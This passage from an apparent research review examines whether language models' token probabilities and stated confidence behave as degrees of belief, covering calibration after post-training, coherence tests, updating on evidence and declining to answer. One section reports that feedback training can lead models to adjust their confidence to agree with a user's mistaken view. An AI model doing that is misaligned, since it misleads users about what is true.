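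If the choice of loss matters, imitation should damage calibration less than training on preferences does. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the base model, one trained to imitate answers, and one trained with both imitation and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Their theory of base-model calibration predicts this result because it relies on log loss over the text itself. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive other kinds of training, though it doesn't imply that they must spoil it.

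*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a similar finding by Xie and colleagues (2026) that imitation tends to produce calibrated confidence, while reward-based methods and DPO cause overconfidence.

### Results from newer models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. To separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, they tested the post-trained models with and without the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the chat format, and 0.22 with it. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% after post-training, but the models' probabilities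 became a less reliable guide to which answers were right.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked at mistakes that a user would find hard to catch. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and counted the wrong answers that scored at least 0.95. Each base model produced between 38 and 104 such answers. Each post-trained model produced between 560 and 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many as its base model.

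That increase overstates the drop in reliability, because the post-trained models also gave many more right answers with a score of at least 0.95. Of all answers with such scores, 96 to 97% were right for the base models and 74 to 89% for the post-trained ones. Someone who trusted every such answer would be wrong about one time in thirty with the base models, and between one time in nine and one time in four with the post-trained ones.

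In this study, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training, which raises the calibration error even if confidence stays the same. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 while accuracy fell by 10 points, so the loss of accuracy could account for about 0.10 of the increase.

In post-trained models, variation between samples barely helps to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to correct the numbers afterwards. Huang and colleagues measured how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. This separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in post-trained models, which is practically no better than guessing. About two-thirds of the post-trained models' high-probability mistakes were the same every time. The sampling settings may have hidden some variation, since the researchers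 used a temperature of 0.7 and discarded unlikely tokens. But if a model gives almost all its probability to a wrong answer on one question and a right answer on another, raising the temperature would not make the wrong answer less probable than the right one.

Huang and colleagues also tested the idea that training on preferences lets the gap between answers grow too far. They limited the gap, more tightly where the model was less certain. In Mistral-7B, this cut high-probability mistakes by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO, and general reasoning scores held up. The training method is evidently part of the cause of these mistakes, although most of them remained.

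### When the model reasons first

Step-by-step reasoning can instead make a model underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models solving maths problems, although the same models were calibrated when they answered immediately.

Suppose a model slips in 30% of its attempts at a problem, and the slips lead to many different wrong numbers. In 50 attempts, about 35 agree on the right number and hardly any of the others agree with one another. The semantic confidence is 0.70, which is the chance that a single attempt is right. But over many such problems the most common answer is right almost every time, so 0.70 understates how sure anyone should be of that answer.

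Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were also underconfident on school maths, but they were overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level problems. This could happen if a model repeats the same mistake in many attempts at a hard problem, so that its most common answer is wrong but makes up a large share of the samples.

Reward training on problems with checkable answers appears to add to the overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models became more confident during this training and that their overconfidence on maths got worse. Before the training, the models already had calibration errors above 0.3 on competition problems, mostly from overconfidence. The paper calls these starting models base models, which seems to conflict with the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found, but researchers also use that term for any model about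 to go through further training.

A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes it, so the probability of the final answer token differs from the share of separate attempts that reach that answer. A number reported for a reasoning model is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which of the two was measured.

### Overconfidence or a category error?

Many papers describe the change after post-training as a failure. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) traces overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model trained on human preferences neglects the alternatives to its favoured answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by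 Leng and colleagues (2025) that the networks used to score answers during training often favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

Wagner and Abend call this a category error. A model trained to respond well should concentrate its probability on its best guess, which usually makes that probability higher than the chance that the guess is right. In their words, the two distributions "were never supposed to coincide". On this view, the repeated finding of overconfidence supports their account, and complaining about it is like faulting a quiz contestant for not giving a second-choice answer 31% of the time.

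Wagner and Abend are right about what a reward for correct answers favours, as the example of the capitals shows. Their argument also explains why the damage seems to depend on the kind of training. But it covers only the probabilities of answers, not the stated percentages that they recommend asking for instead. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each of the four options on MMLU. The average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in the chat format. Concentrating probability on the best guess cannot account for that increase. Some of what the literature calls overconfidence therefore is overconfidence, even if better training can fix it, as Wagner and Abend expect.

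The probabilities can still cause harm despite the category error. A post-trained model will mislead a hospital that lets a program act on any answer above 0.95, even if nobody intended the number to measure accuracy. Developers can also choose a different aim, for instance by rewarding calibrated reports or limiting the gap between answers. Hu and colleagues think that training on human feedback can worsen some forms of miscalibration, but they describe the precise relationship between training aims, variety in answers and calibration as an open empirical question.

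Layer-by-layer results from Mistral-7B give little support to the idea that a post-trained model keeps its original doubt somewhere inside and hides it only at the end. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this by converting the network's state at each layer into token probabilities. When the model made a high-probability mistake, the wrong answer had almost no lead until about 85% of the way through the layers, and then its lead grew sharply. But the model settled on its high-probability right answers equally late, so the late jump does not identify the answers it should have doubted.

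### Truth as a standard

Hofweber and colleagues think that post-training may give models beliefs that base models lack. They hold that a belief is defective if it is false, and they explain this by comparing belief with imagination. Someone who is not the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that they are, but they do make one by believing it, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen.

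A base model's internal states only have to help it predict text, so they can serve their function while representing the world falsely. A false but simple picture might help more than a true one.

Besides rewarding truthful answers, Hofweber and colleagues suggest two other ways for truth to become the standard. A model could receive camera images that keep its internal states responsive to its surroundings, or developers could train it on text chosen because it is true. Text that just happened to be true would not be enough, because the argument concerns the purpose of those states.

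Hofweber and colleagues raise a difficulty for their own argument, which is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most raters think that Sydney is the capital, the training will favour "Sydney" and select states that match the raters' opinions. Hofweber and colleagues leave the problem open and compare it to an old question about people, whose senses may connect them only to how the world appears. The comparison helps their case, since few would say that people lack beliefs just because they sometimes misperceive things. Checking answers automatically against a key reduces the reliance on raters' opinions, although someone still has to write the key.

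Even if the argument succeeds, the probability of an answer need not be a degree of belief. By Hofweber and colleagues' account, base models have well-calibrated probabilities but probably no beliefs for them to measure. Post-trained models may have beliefs, but post-training can also push their probabilities away from any sensible degree of confidence. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by its probabilities for assent and dissent. If reward training moves the probability of "yes" from 0.69 to 0.99, their definition implies that the model has become almost certain, although it has received no new evidence. They also say that a stronger belief should be harder to give up given contrary evidence. If the model abandons "Canberra" just as readily as before, the higher number does not measure the strength of its belief.

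### The assistant as the implied writer

On the writer-prediction reading, a base model has to infer who is writing. When a post-trained model replies in a chat, the writer is always the assistant, so the probability on "Canberra" becomes an estimate of how likely the assistant is to say it.

Wagner and Abend describe training as a way to control which agent answers. Reward training makes a helpful agent more likely regardless of the text. Imitation training directly adjusts the probability of an agent given a request. Worked examples in a prompt don't change the network, but a text full of careful answers is evidence of a careful agent.

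Suppose a base model has a credence of 0.98 that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It considers the text equally likely to come from a careful writer, who names the true capital, or a careless one, who writes "Sydney" 40% of the time regardless and otherwise names the true capital. Its probability for "Canberra" is then 0.78. If post-training makes the careful writer 99% likely, that probability rises to 0.98. The model has learned nothing about Australia here either, but the change brings the probability closer to the model's credence. A rise after post-training can come from giving less weight to careless writers' mistakes, concentrating probability on a best guess, or both.

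GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA fit the idea that post-training changes the speaker. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at rejecting popular misconceptions, but the post-trained version was much better, even though post-training hardly affected exam results. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained questions from TruthfulQA, so some of the gain could have come from the model having seen them.

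The chat format should also matter on this account, because it tells the model that the assistant is speaking. Huang and colleagues counted high-probability mistakes with and without it:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama, so their counts don't support their conclusion that changes to the network account for most of it. On MMLU, the format had a much smaller effect than the training, possibly because a lettered list leaves less room for the assistant's manner to influence the answer.

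Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested more directly how the speaker affects a model's confidence. They showed a post-trained model a question and one of its four possible answers, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked whether the answer was right. P(True) was 0.16 higher on average when the answer appeared to come from the assistant. The confidence the model stated in words rose by more, equivalent to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

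A credence in an answer should not rise because the assistant gave it. A user's answer may be new evidence, but the assistant has no information that the model lacks. The writer-prediction reading easily explains the rise, since a speaker who has just given an answer will usually stand by it. The researchers reduced overconfidence without retraining by presenting the model's own answers as the user's.

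The assistant's general confidence may also be a trait of the character. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six frontier models tried to judge writers' ages from their answers and stated how confident they were. For five of the six, judgments made with higher confidence were no more likely, or even less likely, to be right. The models' average confidence still differed widely and consistently, so on this task stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether it was right.

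After reward training, these probabilities are hard to call predictions. A base model's prediction can be wrong because someone else has already written the next word. The same is true during imitation, when the model tries to match answers that people or other models have written. After reward training, the assistant says whatever the model produces, so there is no independent assistant whose words could prove the model wrong. Wagner and Abend cite Li and colleagues (2024), who describe this training as turning a model of the world into an agent. The probability on "Canberra" is then better described as the assistant's tendency to say it, and whether this tendency reflects a degree of belief depends on what the training rewarded.

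The next table shows the tendency that each training scheme favours when the model's credence in Canberra is 0.69, Sydney is the only alternative, and the training has fully succeeded:

| What the training favours | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|
| Matching answers by people who looked up the capital | 0.69 |
| One point for a right answer, nothing otherwise | 1 |
| The same, with a penalty of β = ⅓ for moving from 0.69 | 0.87 |
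| One point for a right answer, minus three for a wrong one, nothing for "I don't know" | 0 |

In the last row, naming Canberra would score 0.69 − 3 × 0.31 = −0.24 on average, so the assistant should always say that it doesn't know. All four assistants have the same credence, but only the first has a probability equal to it.

The two readings coincide in that row, as they do in a well-made quiz, because the model is unsure only about what is true. They also coincide when the model has almost no doubt and the assistant is truthful, since all four schemes then give "Canberra" a probability close to 1. But a probability close to 1 doesn't show that the model has almost no doubt, because the second scheme produces a probability of 1 from a credence of 0.69. Even then, if the reward was for correct answers, the assistant's usual answer is the one the model treats as most likely to be true.

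Even the ranking can fail if training rewarded something other than truth. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that training on human feedback can teach models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user. If a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, such a model may give "Sydney" a high probability because the assistant would agree with the user, whatever the model's credence in Canberra.

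## Testing whether the number behaves as a degree of belief

Someone who is 69% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia should be 31% sure that it isn't. They should be reluctant to bet heavily on Canberra, and they should become surer if they read on a government website that it is the capital. A model's 0.69 for "Canberra" may or may not fit this pattern, whatever kind of training produced it. The better it fits, the stronger the case for calling it a degree of belief.

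Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for a belief-like state. They wrote them for states inside the network, which researchers read with a small separate program called a probe, and they doubt that outputs alone can reveal stable beliefs. But each standard also suggests a question about answer probabilities:

| Standard | What it requires | Question for an answer probability |
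|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should have learned | Are answers with a high probability usually right? |
| Coherence | Related claims fit together, and rewording a claim makes no difference | Do a claim and its negation sum to 1? |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across subjects | Does one rule for converting probabilities work for both geography and medicine? |
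| Use | The model relies on the state in deciding what to write | Does the model hold back when the probability is low? |

All four criteria can be met to different degrees. Accuracy is not enough by itself, because a probe that does well on any practical test could be tracking another property that coincides with truth on that test, such as being true and easy to check online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that recognised true statements more than 80% of the time. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence and use therefore provide evidence that a calibration test can't.

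### Checking that related answers fit together

Suppose a researcher converts a model's answers into these probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.69 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia | 0.45 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia and has a university | 0.75 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia, given that a government website says so | 0.60 |

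The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1, but the first two sum to 1.14. The claim about the university has a higher probability than the plain claim about the capital, even though it can't be true unless the plain claim is true. The website lowered the probability when it should have raised it. If such a website is nine times as likely to name Canberra when Canberra is the capital as when it isn't, Bayes' rule would raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.95.

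The traditional argument for these rules concerns bets. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a claim is true. Someone with a credence of 0.69 in the claim should consider 69p a fair price for the ticket. If they also have a credence of 0.45 in the claim's negation, they would pay £1.14 for a ticket on each. Exactly one of the tickets will pay £1, so they lose 14p whatever the capital is. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

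Coherence checks don't require knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences in "even" and "odd" still sum to 1. The claims do have to be precise, because a model could reasonably accept a vague statement on one interpretation and its negation on another. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) criticises earlier research for using vague statements such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck".

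### What coherence tests have found

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested whether training on consistent texts produces a coherent model. They invented a language whose sentences state which of two objects comes first in an order of 200. Each of 60 collections contained 100,000 texts by 15 imaginary authors. Each author held consistent beliefs about the order, but the authors disagreed with one another. Betz and Richardson trained a small network on each collection, then blanked out the word for "before" or "after" in a sentence. They took the network's probability for "before" as its credence that the object named first in the sentence came earlier in the order.

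The credences in a statement and its negation summed to about 1. This is weak evidence of coherence, because the two sentences differ only in the missing word, and only two words can sensibly fill the gap. The networks did worse on a rule that links several credences:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

Both sides are the probability that A and B are both true, so they should be equal, but for many pairs of statements they were not. Changing the order of two pieces of evidence in the prompt also changed the networks' credences, although it should have made no difference.

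Other researchers have tested the probabilities that models state in words. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One example is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

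The sums of the models' answers were typically above zero. Sums with two more added terms than subtracted ones were further from zero than sums with one more, as in experiments with people. The larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, pull each estimate towards the middle of the scale. If an underlying probability is θ, the average judgment is

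(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the amount of evidence about the event, and β is the strength of the pull. With N = 10 and β = 1, every judgment is five-sixths of θ plus 0.083. The parts that depend on θ cancel in the sum above, but 0.083 remains. The judged probabilities of a claim and its negation would still sum to exactly 1, so a model with this fault could pass the most common coherence test.

Current models' probabilities are also incoherent, and the degree depends on how researchers obtain them. The 2026 paper *Beyond calibration* (not the 2022 paper with the same main title) compared Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each option, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. It measured how far the probabilities of a claim and its negation were from summing to 1. Jev scored 0.064, while Qwen scored 0.122 with its stated probabilities and 0.293 with its first-token probabilities.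 Jev's probabilities for single statements were biased toward agreement, so its probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which was correct, summed to about 1.14 instead of 1.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports much larger errors for a Qwen reasoning model that rated rival answers to the same question one at a time. Its confidences in those answers should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 4.1 with P(True) and 5.1 with stated confidence, because the model gave confidences near 1 to many incompatible answers.

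The same paper tested sampled answers with two-step questions, such as "In what year was Australia's capital founded?" It compared the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence after the first step was filled in, as in "In what year was Canberra founded?" The paper treats the second question as logically easier, so confidence should not be lower, but it was lower for 31.0% of questions.

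This figure probably overstates the model's incoherence. If a model is 90% sure that Australia's capital is Sydney, and certain that Sydney was founded in 1788, it should answer "1788" with about 90% confidence when asked when the capital was founded. It may be only 40% sure of its answer when asked when Canberra was founded. The test counts this as a violation, but the model is coherent and mistaken about the capital. Chance also adds violations, since the paper estimated each confidence from 16 samples. If a model gives its usual answer half the time on both questions, the two-step question will get the higher estimated confidence in about 43% of comparisons.

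Testing for perfect coherence is not very informative either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to check whether models' internal states satisfied four inequalities. At most 0.206% of pairs of statements satisfied all four. But the paper tested statements that the probe had classed as believed, so their probability of being false was often tiny. One inequality used that probability as an upper limit, so even a small error could violate it. The number of violations therefore reveals little about their size.

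### Why a good predictor can be incoherent

Incoherence is easy to explain if token probabilities are predictions of what a writer would say. Hofweber and colleagues point out that language models learn from many people's writing, which taken together isn't coherent, so it isn't obvious why a model should be.

A model that predicts what writers would say can be coherent even when the writers disagree. Suppose 69% of writers say that Canberra is the capital of Australia and 31% say that it isn't. If each writer consistently affirms either the claim or its negation, but not both, the shares sum to 1, and a model that matches them will pass the coherence test.

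The shares can stop adding up if some writers are inconsistent themselves. Suppose 20% of writers say yes to whatever anyone asks, and the other 80% split 69 to 31 as before. The share who say yes to each question is then

Canberra is the capital: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.69 = 0.75

Canberra is not the capital: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.31 = 0.45

The total is 1.20. A model that gave coherent probabilities here would predict these writers less accurately, as measured by log loss. Jev's results look similar, though the totals exceed 1 by less. If 7% of answers were "yes" regardless of the claim, the probabilities of three exclusive labels would sum to 1.14 and those of a claim and its negation to 1.07, close to what *Beyond calibration* found. That doesn't show that Jev is predicting such writers, because post-training could also have made it too agreeable.

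Even if every writer is consistent, the shares of yes answers can be incoherent when different people answer each question. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" might appear mostly in quizzes, where 95% of answers are yes. "Isn't Sydney the capital of Australia?" might appear mostly in forums, where 30% are yes. The best predictions of a yes are then 0.95 and 0.30, which add up to more than 1 although only one city can be the capital.

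Some of the failures in Betz and Richardson's experiment have a different explanation. Suppose three authors rank objects A, B and C in these orders:

| Author | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Two of the three authors put A before B, and two put B before C, but only one puts A before C. One of Betz and Richardson's tests requires the credence in "A before C" to be at least the product of the other two credences. The authors' shares fail this test, because the share for "A before C" is 0.33 and the product of the other two is 0.44. More than 15% of such tests could fail, depending on the network. The shares are still consistent with the laws of probability, because they are the chances of hearing each statement from a randomly chosen author, and Betz and Richardson acknowledge that this test goes beyond those laws. But a network that always gave the majority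 answer would contradict itself, by putting A before B, B before C and C before A.

Incoherence does not rule out belief, since people's credences are incoherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people are coherent enough for the idea of belief to be useful, and they apply the same standard to models. The incoherence may also come from the measurement. A model could have coherent credences but appear incoherent because its yes-or-no answers favour "yes".

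Coherence does not prove belief either, because predictions of a single consistent writer would pass every test in this section, even if the model represented all that writer's opinions as false. Herrmann and Levinstein give the similar example of a state that tracks whether most Westerners believe a sentence. Coherence is most informative when the model's likely writers contradict themselves, because predicting those writers would not produce coherent probabilities.

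### Changing a belief in response to evidence

The standard rule for learning from evidence is that the new credence in a claim should equal the old credence in it given the evidence:

new P(A) = old P(A given E)

This rule is hard to test by adding evidence to a prompt. The usual way to measure a model's credence in A given E is to put E in the prompt and read the probability of A. The model's new credence after reading E is measured the same way, so the two numbers match automatically. A better test is to predict the new credence from separate measurements, such as how likely the evidence is if Canberra is the capital and if it isn't. Dixon's test with contradictory evidence checked only the direction of the change.

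Betz and Richardson avoided the problem by training their networks on the evidence. They first had each network write texts based on its strongest beliefs and then learn from those texts, which made its credences considerably more coherent. Then, in a fifth of the prompts for new texts, they included a statement that contradicted something all the writers had agreed on.

The networks came to accept the statement fully and adjusted related credences, usually in the direction the rule requires. They also changed their credences conditional on the evidence, which the rule forbids. Betz and Richardson describe them as "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". A network trained only on the new statement, without writing its own texts, also accepted the statement, but its other credences became badly incoherent.

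Betz and Richardson see these results as support for the view that language models can hold and revise beliefs. But the networks could also have become more coherent by predicting what a writer would say. Before this stage, each network had learned from 15 authors who disagreed. Afterwards, most of its training sentences came from a single author, the network itself, so we would expect a predictor to become more consistent too.

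If engineers edit a trained model so that it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, it is unclear what should happen to its answers about where parliament sits. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* lists the unknown consequences of an edit among twelve open problems, and also questions whether models have editable beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein leave changes in belief over time out of their four standards, partly because philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one moment.

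### Declining to answer

A belief should also affect what its holder does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer when they lack confidence. The researchers gave 1,000 factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It had to choose one of four options every time, and they recorded the probability of the option it chose.

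They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, which was not to answer. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions.

The probability from the first round predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline in the second. When its confidence was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline, and each extra ten points of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points. Kumaran and colleagues also considered how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over repeated runs, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and its topic. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as any of these.

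The 77% is a rescaled token probability. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too high, so the researchers applied a temperature of 4.1 to make them match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. If the other three options are equally likely, a confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.9998, and a raw probability of 0.69 becomes a confidence of only 35%. The raw probabilities evidently contain information that helps predict GPT-4o's decisions, but treating them as degrees of belief would greatly overstate how sure the model was.

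Confidence also only partly explains which questions GPT-4o declined. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to only 69.1%. The rescaled probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had declined the questions it was least confident about, its accuracy on the rest would probably have exceeded 90%.

The researchers also showed each model its first-round answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. This verbal confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy than the rescaled probability, but for all four models in the analysis it improved predictions of when the model would decline to answer. The two measures correlated only moderately, at about 0.3 to 0.4. So if a model has one degree of belief in its answer, the answer probability does not fully capture it.

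In another round, the prompt told the model to decline if its confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction precisely. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%.

The researchers used the same prompt for a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, but it had little effect on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose one that made Gemma decline every time at a threshold of 100%. They excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions in the second round. In some models, confidence may therefore influence decisions only after the prompt makes declining a realistic choice.

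### Changing confidence from the inside

These results show that confidence predicts declining, but a third factor could cause both. To test whether confidence causes declining, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly favored answering over declining and 25 on which it only slightly did. They subtracted the average activity for the second group from the average for the first. Then, while Gemma processed new questions, they either added this difference to its activity or subtracted it.

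With no intervention, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. A statistical analysis attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between declining and the best answer, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

The size of the effect is good evidence that the researchers found activity that controls whether Gemma declines to answer, but weaker evidence that this activity represents belief in the answer. They had chosen the questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the difference in activity could instead represent a general willingness to answer. The statistical analysis doesn't settle this, because Gemma always chose its most probable option. It declined exactly when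 declining was more probable than every answer, so shifting probability between answering and declining is almost the same as changing the decision.

Accuracy partly tests whether the signal tracks correctness. When pushed toward low confidence, Gemma answered only a third of the questions, with 59.2% accuracy. When it answered 93% of them, its accuracy was 53.7%. The difference should have been much larger if Gemma had good information about which answers were right. The signal effectively controlled how often Gemma answered, but was only slightly related to whether it was right.

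### Confidence and the strength of evidence

Researchers can control how much evidence a model has when they ask it about pictures, which they cannot do with trivia questions. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, showed models pairs of noisy patches and asked which had the higher contrast. In other tasks, they asked which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round.

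The study measured confidence by the difference between the scores of the two possible answers before the model turned them into probabilities. If these are the only two answers, the difference equals the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 0.69 corresponds to a difference of 0.80. The researchers looked for four signatures of a signal from which an ideal observer could calculate the chance of being right:

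| Signature | What the study looked for |
|---|---|
| Choice | Stronger evidence for an answer makes the model choose it more often |
| Graded evidence | Stronger evidence for an answer raises its score relative to the other |
| Confidence at fixed difficulty | Among equally difficult pictures, larger differences go with more right answers |
| Opposite slopes | As evidence gets stronger, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones |

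The last signature may seem odd, since stronger evidence ought to make an observer more confident. The explanation is that an observer sees the evidence imperfectly. If the true strength is Δ and the random error is ε, the observer works with

d = Δ + ε

When Δ is positive, the observer answers correctly if d is above zero and wrongly if d is below it. Confidence depends on how far d is from zero. When the evidence is strong, it takes a large error in perception to produce a wrong answer, and errors that large seldom go much further than needed. The mistakes therefore fall close to zero, where confidence is low. If ε follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are:

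| Strength of evidence | Right answers | Average distance from zero when right | Average distance from zero when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

A language model gives the same scores whenever it is shown the same picture, so the researchers varied irrelevant details, such as the exact pattern of noise, as a substitute for random errors in perception.

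Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, showed all four signatures on all three tasks. Gemini Flash 3 and two Gemma models gave similar results, although one Gemma model's confidence on wrong answers stayed flat on the contrast task. The researchers excluded one task on which the other Gemma model did little better than chance. The pattern also appeared when Qwen and a Gemma model judged which of two cities had the larger population. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, but as the population difference grew, its confidence still rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong.

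On the contrast task, the researchers then told Qwen to withhold its answer if it had less than a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. The ones it kept were 99.95% accurate, compared with 92.2% for all its answers. A simple cut-off on confidence would have kept or withheld the same answers in 91.6% of cases, and would have raised the accuracy of the kept ones by only 0.05 percentage points. Qwen was therefore good at ranking its answers by reliability, but it applied the 60% rule very badly, since 91.2% of the answers it withheld were right.

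Only part of the pattern appeared in more complex visual reasoning. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects, while the researchers varied how blurred the pictures were. At a given level of blur, higher confidence still went with more right answers. But as the pictures became clearer, confidence in wrong answers stayed flat in three of the four tests and rose in the fourth.

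Kumaran and colleagues argue that this result neither confirms nor refutes their account. Raising the contrast of one patch favours one answer, but blurring a scene only removes information, and nobody knows how the models turn the remaining information into evidence. Their argument is reasonable, but it means that the strongest evidence comes from simple choices, where researchers can specify what an ideal observer would do.

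The four signatures also cannot distinguish a probability of being right from the strength of the evidence. A sensible observer will be less confident about a large difference in contrast seen through a dirty window than about the same difference seen clearly. A signal that measured only the size of the difference would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength, which the study did not do.

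### Does use in decisions show belief?

Keeling and Street wanted evidence of a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour, and the experiment on Gemma provides some. If a state reflects how good an answer is and makes the model answer or decline accordingly, it does much of what we expect of a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one inferred credence can predict several kinds of response also suggests that models have something like degrees of belief.

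But a model that predicts a cautious speaker could behave the same way. A prompt with the advice that it is better to be safe than sorry implies a speaker who declines when unsure, so a good predictor would choose the fifth option on questions that such a speaker would find hard. Kumaran and colleagues' controls do not rule this out. They measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own accuracy, not by how hard people find the questions, and in their comparison with Wikipedia they found no usable article for 320 of the 1,000 questions.

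Supporters of the credence reading can reply that the speaker in these experiments is the assistant, which has no information except the model's. The model has to use its own lack of information to predict when an honest assistant will be unsure, much as it does when it predicts the answers in a reliable quiz. If the model does this consistently, it is hard to say what a believer has that the model lacks. The reply is weaker if the model instead predicts the caution of a typical person, who may be unsure of things the model has learned well.

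Most of these tasks cannot separate the two explanations because they don't involve common misconceptions. Few people have a firm but wrong opinion about who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award or which of two noisy patches has the higher contrast. The city comparisons may involve some misconceptions, for instance in pairs where the smaller city is more famous, but the study did not analyse those pairs separately.

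A better test would allow blank answers on questions where the model's likely credence differs from its prediction of what the writer would say. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.98 that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but gives "Canberra" a probability of only 0.69 because it expects 30% of writers to put "Sydney" regardless of which city is correct. The prompt then adds that the writer can leave the question blank, and that a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, so answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of 75%. The model should answer if its credence controls the decision, and leave a blank if the 0.69 does. If it is instead predicting careless writers, it should answer "Sydney" fairly often and leave few blanks, because people who are wrong about the capital seldom realise it.

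Even if the tests clearly supported the credence reading, the answer probability itself might not be a belief. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that Gemma's internal activity just before it answered accounted for 58% of the variation in its rescaled answer probability and 39% of the variation in its verbal confidence. Once they had used that activity to predict one measure, adding the other hardly improved the prediction. They conclude that both measures imperfectly reflect a richer internal state. If Gemma has a degree of belief in an answer, that state is a better candidate for it than the answer probability, which is an indirect measure of it.
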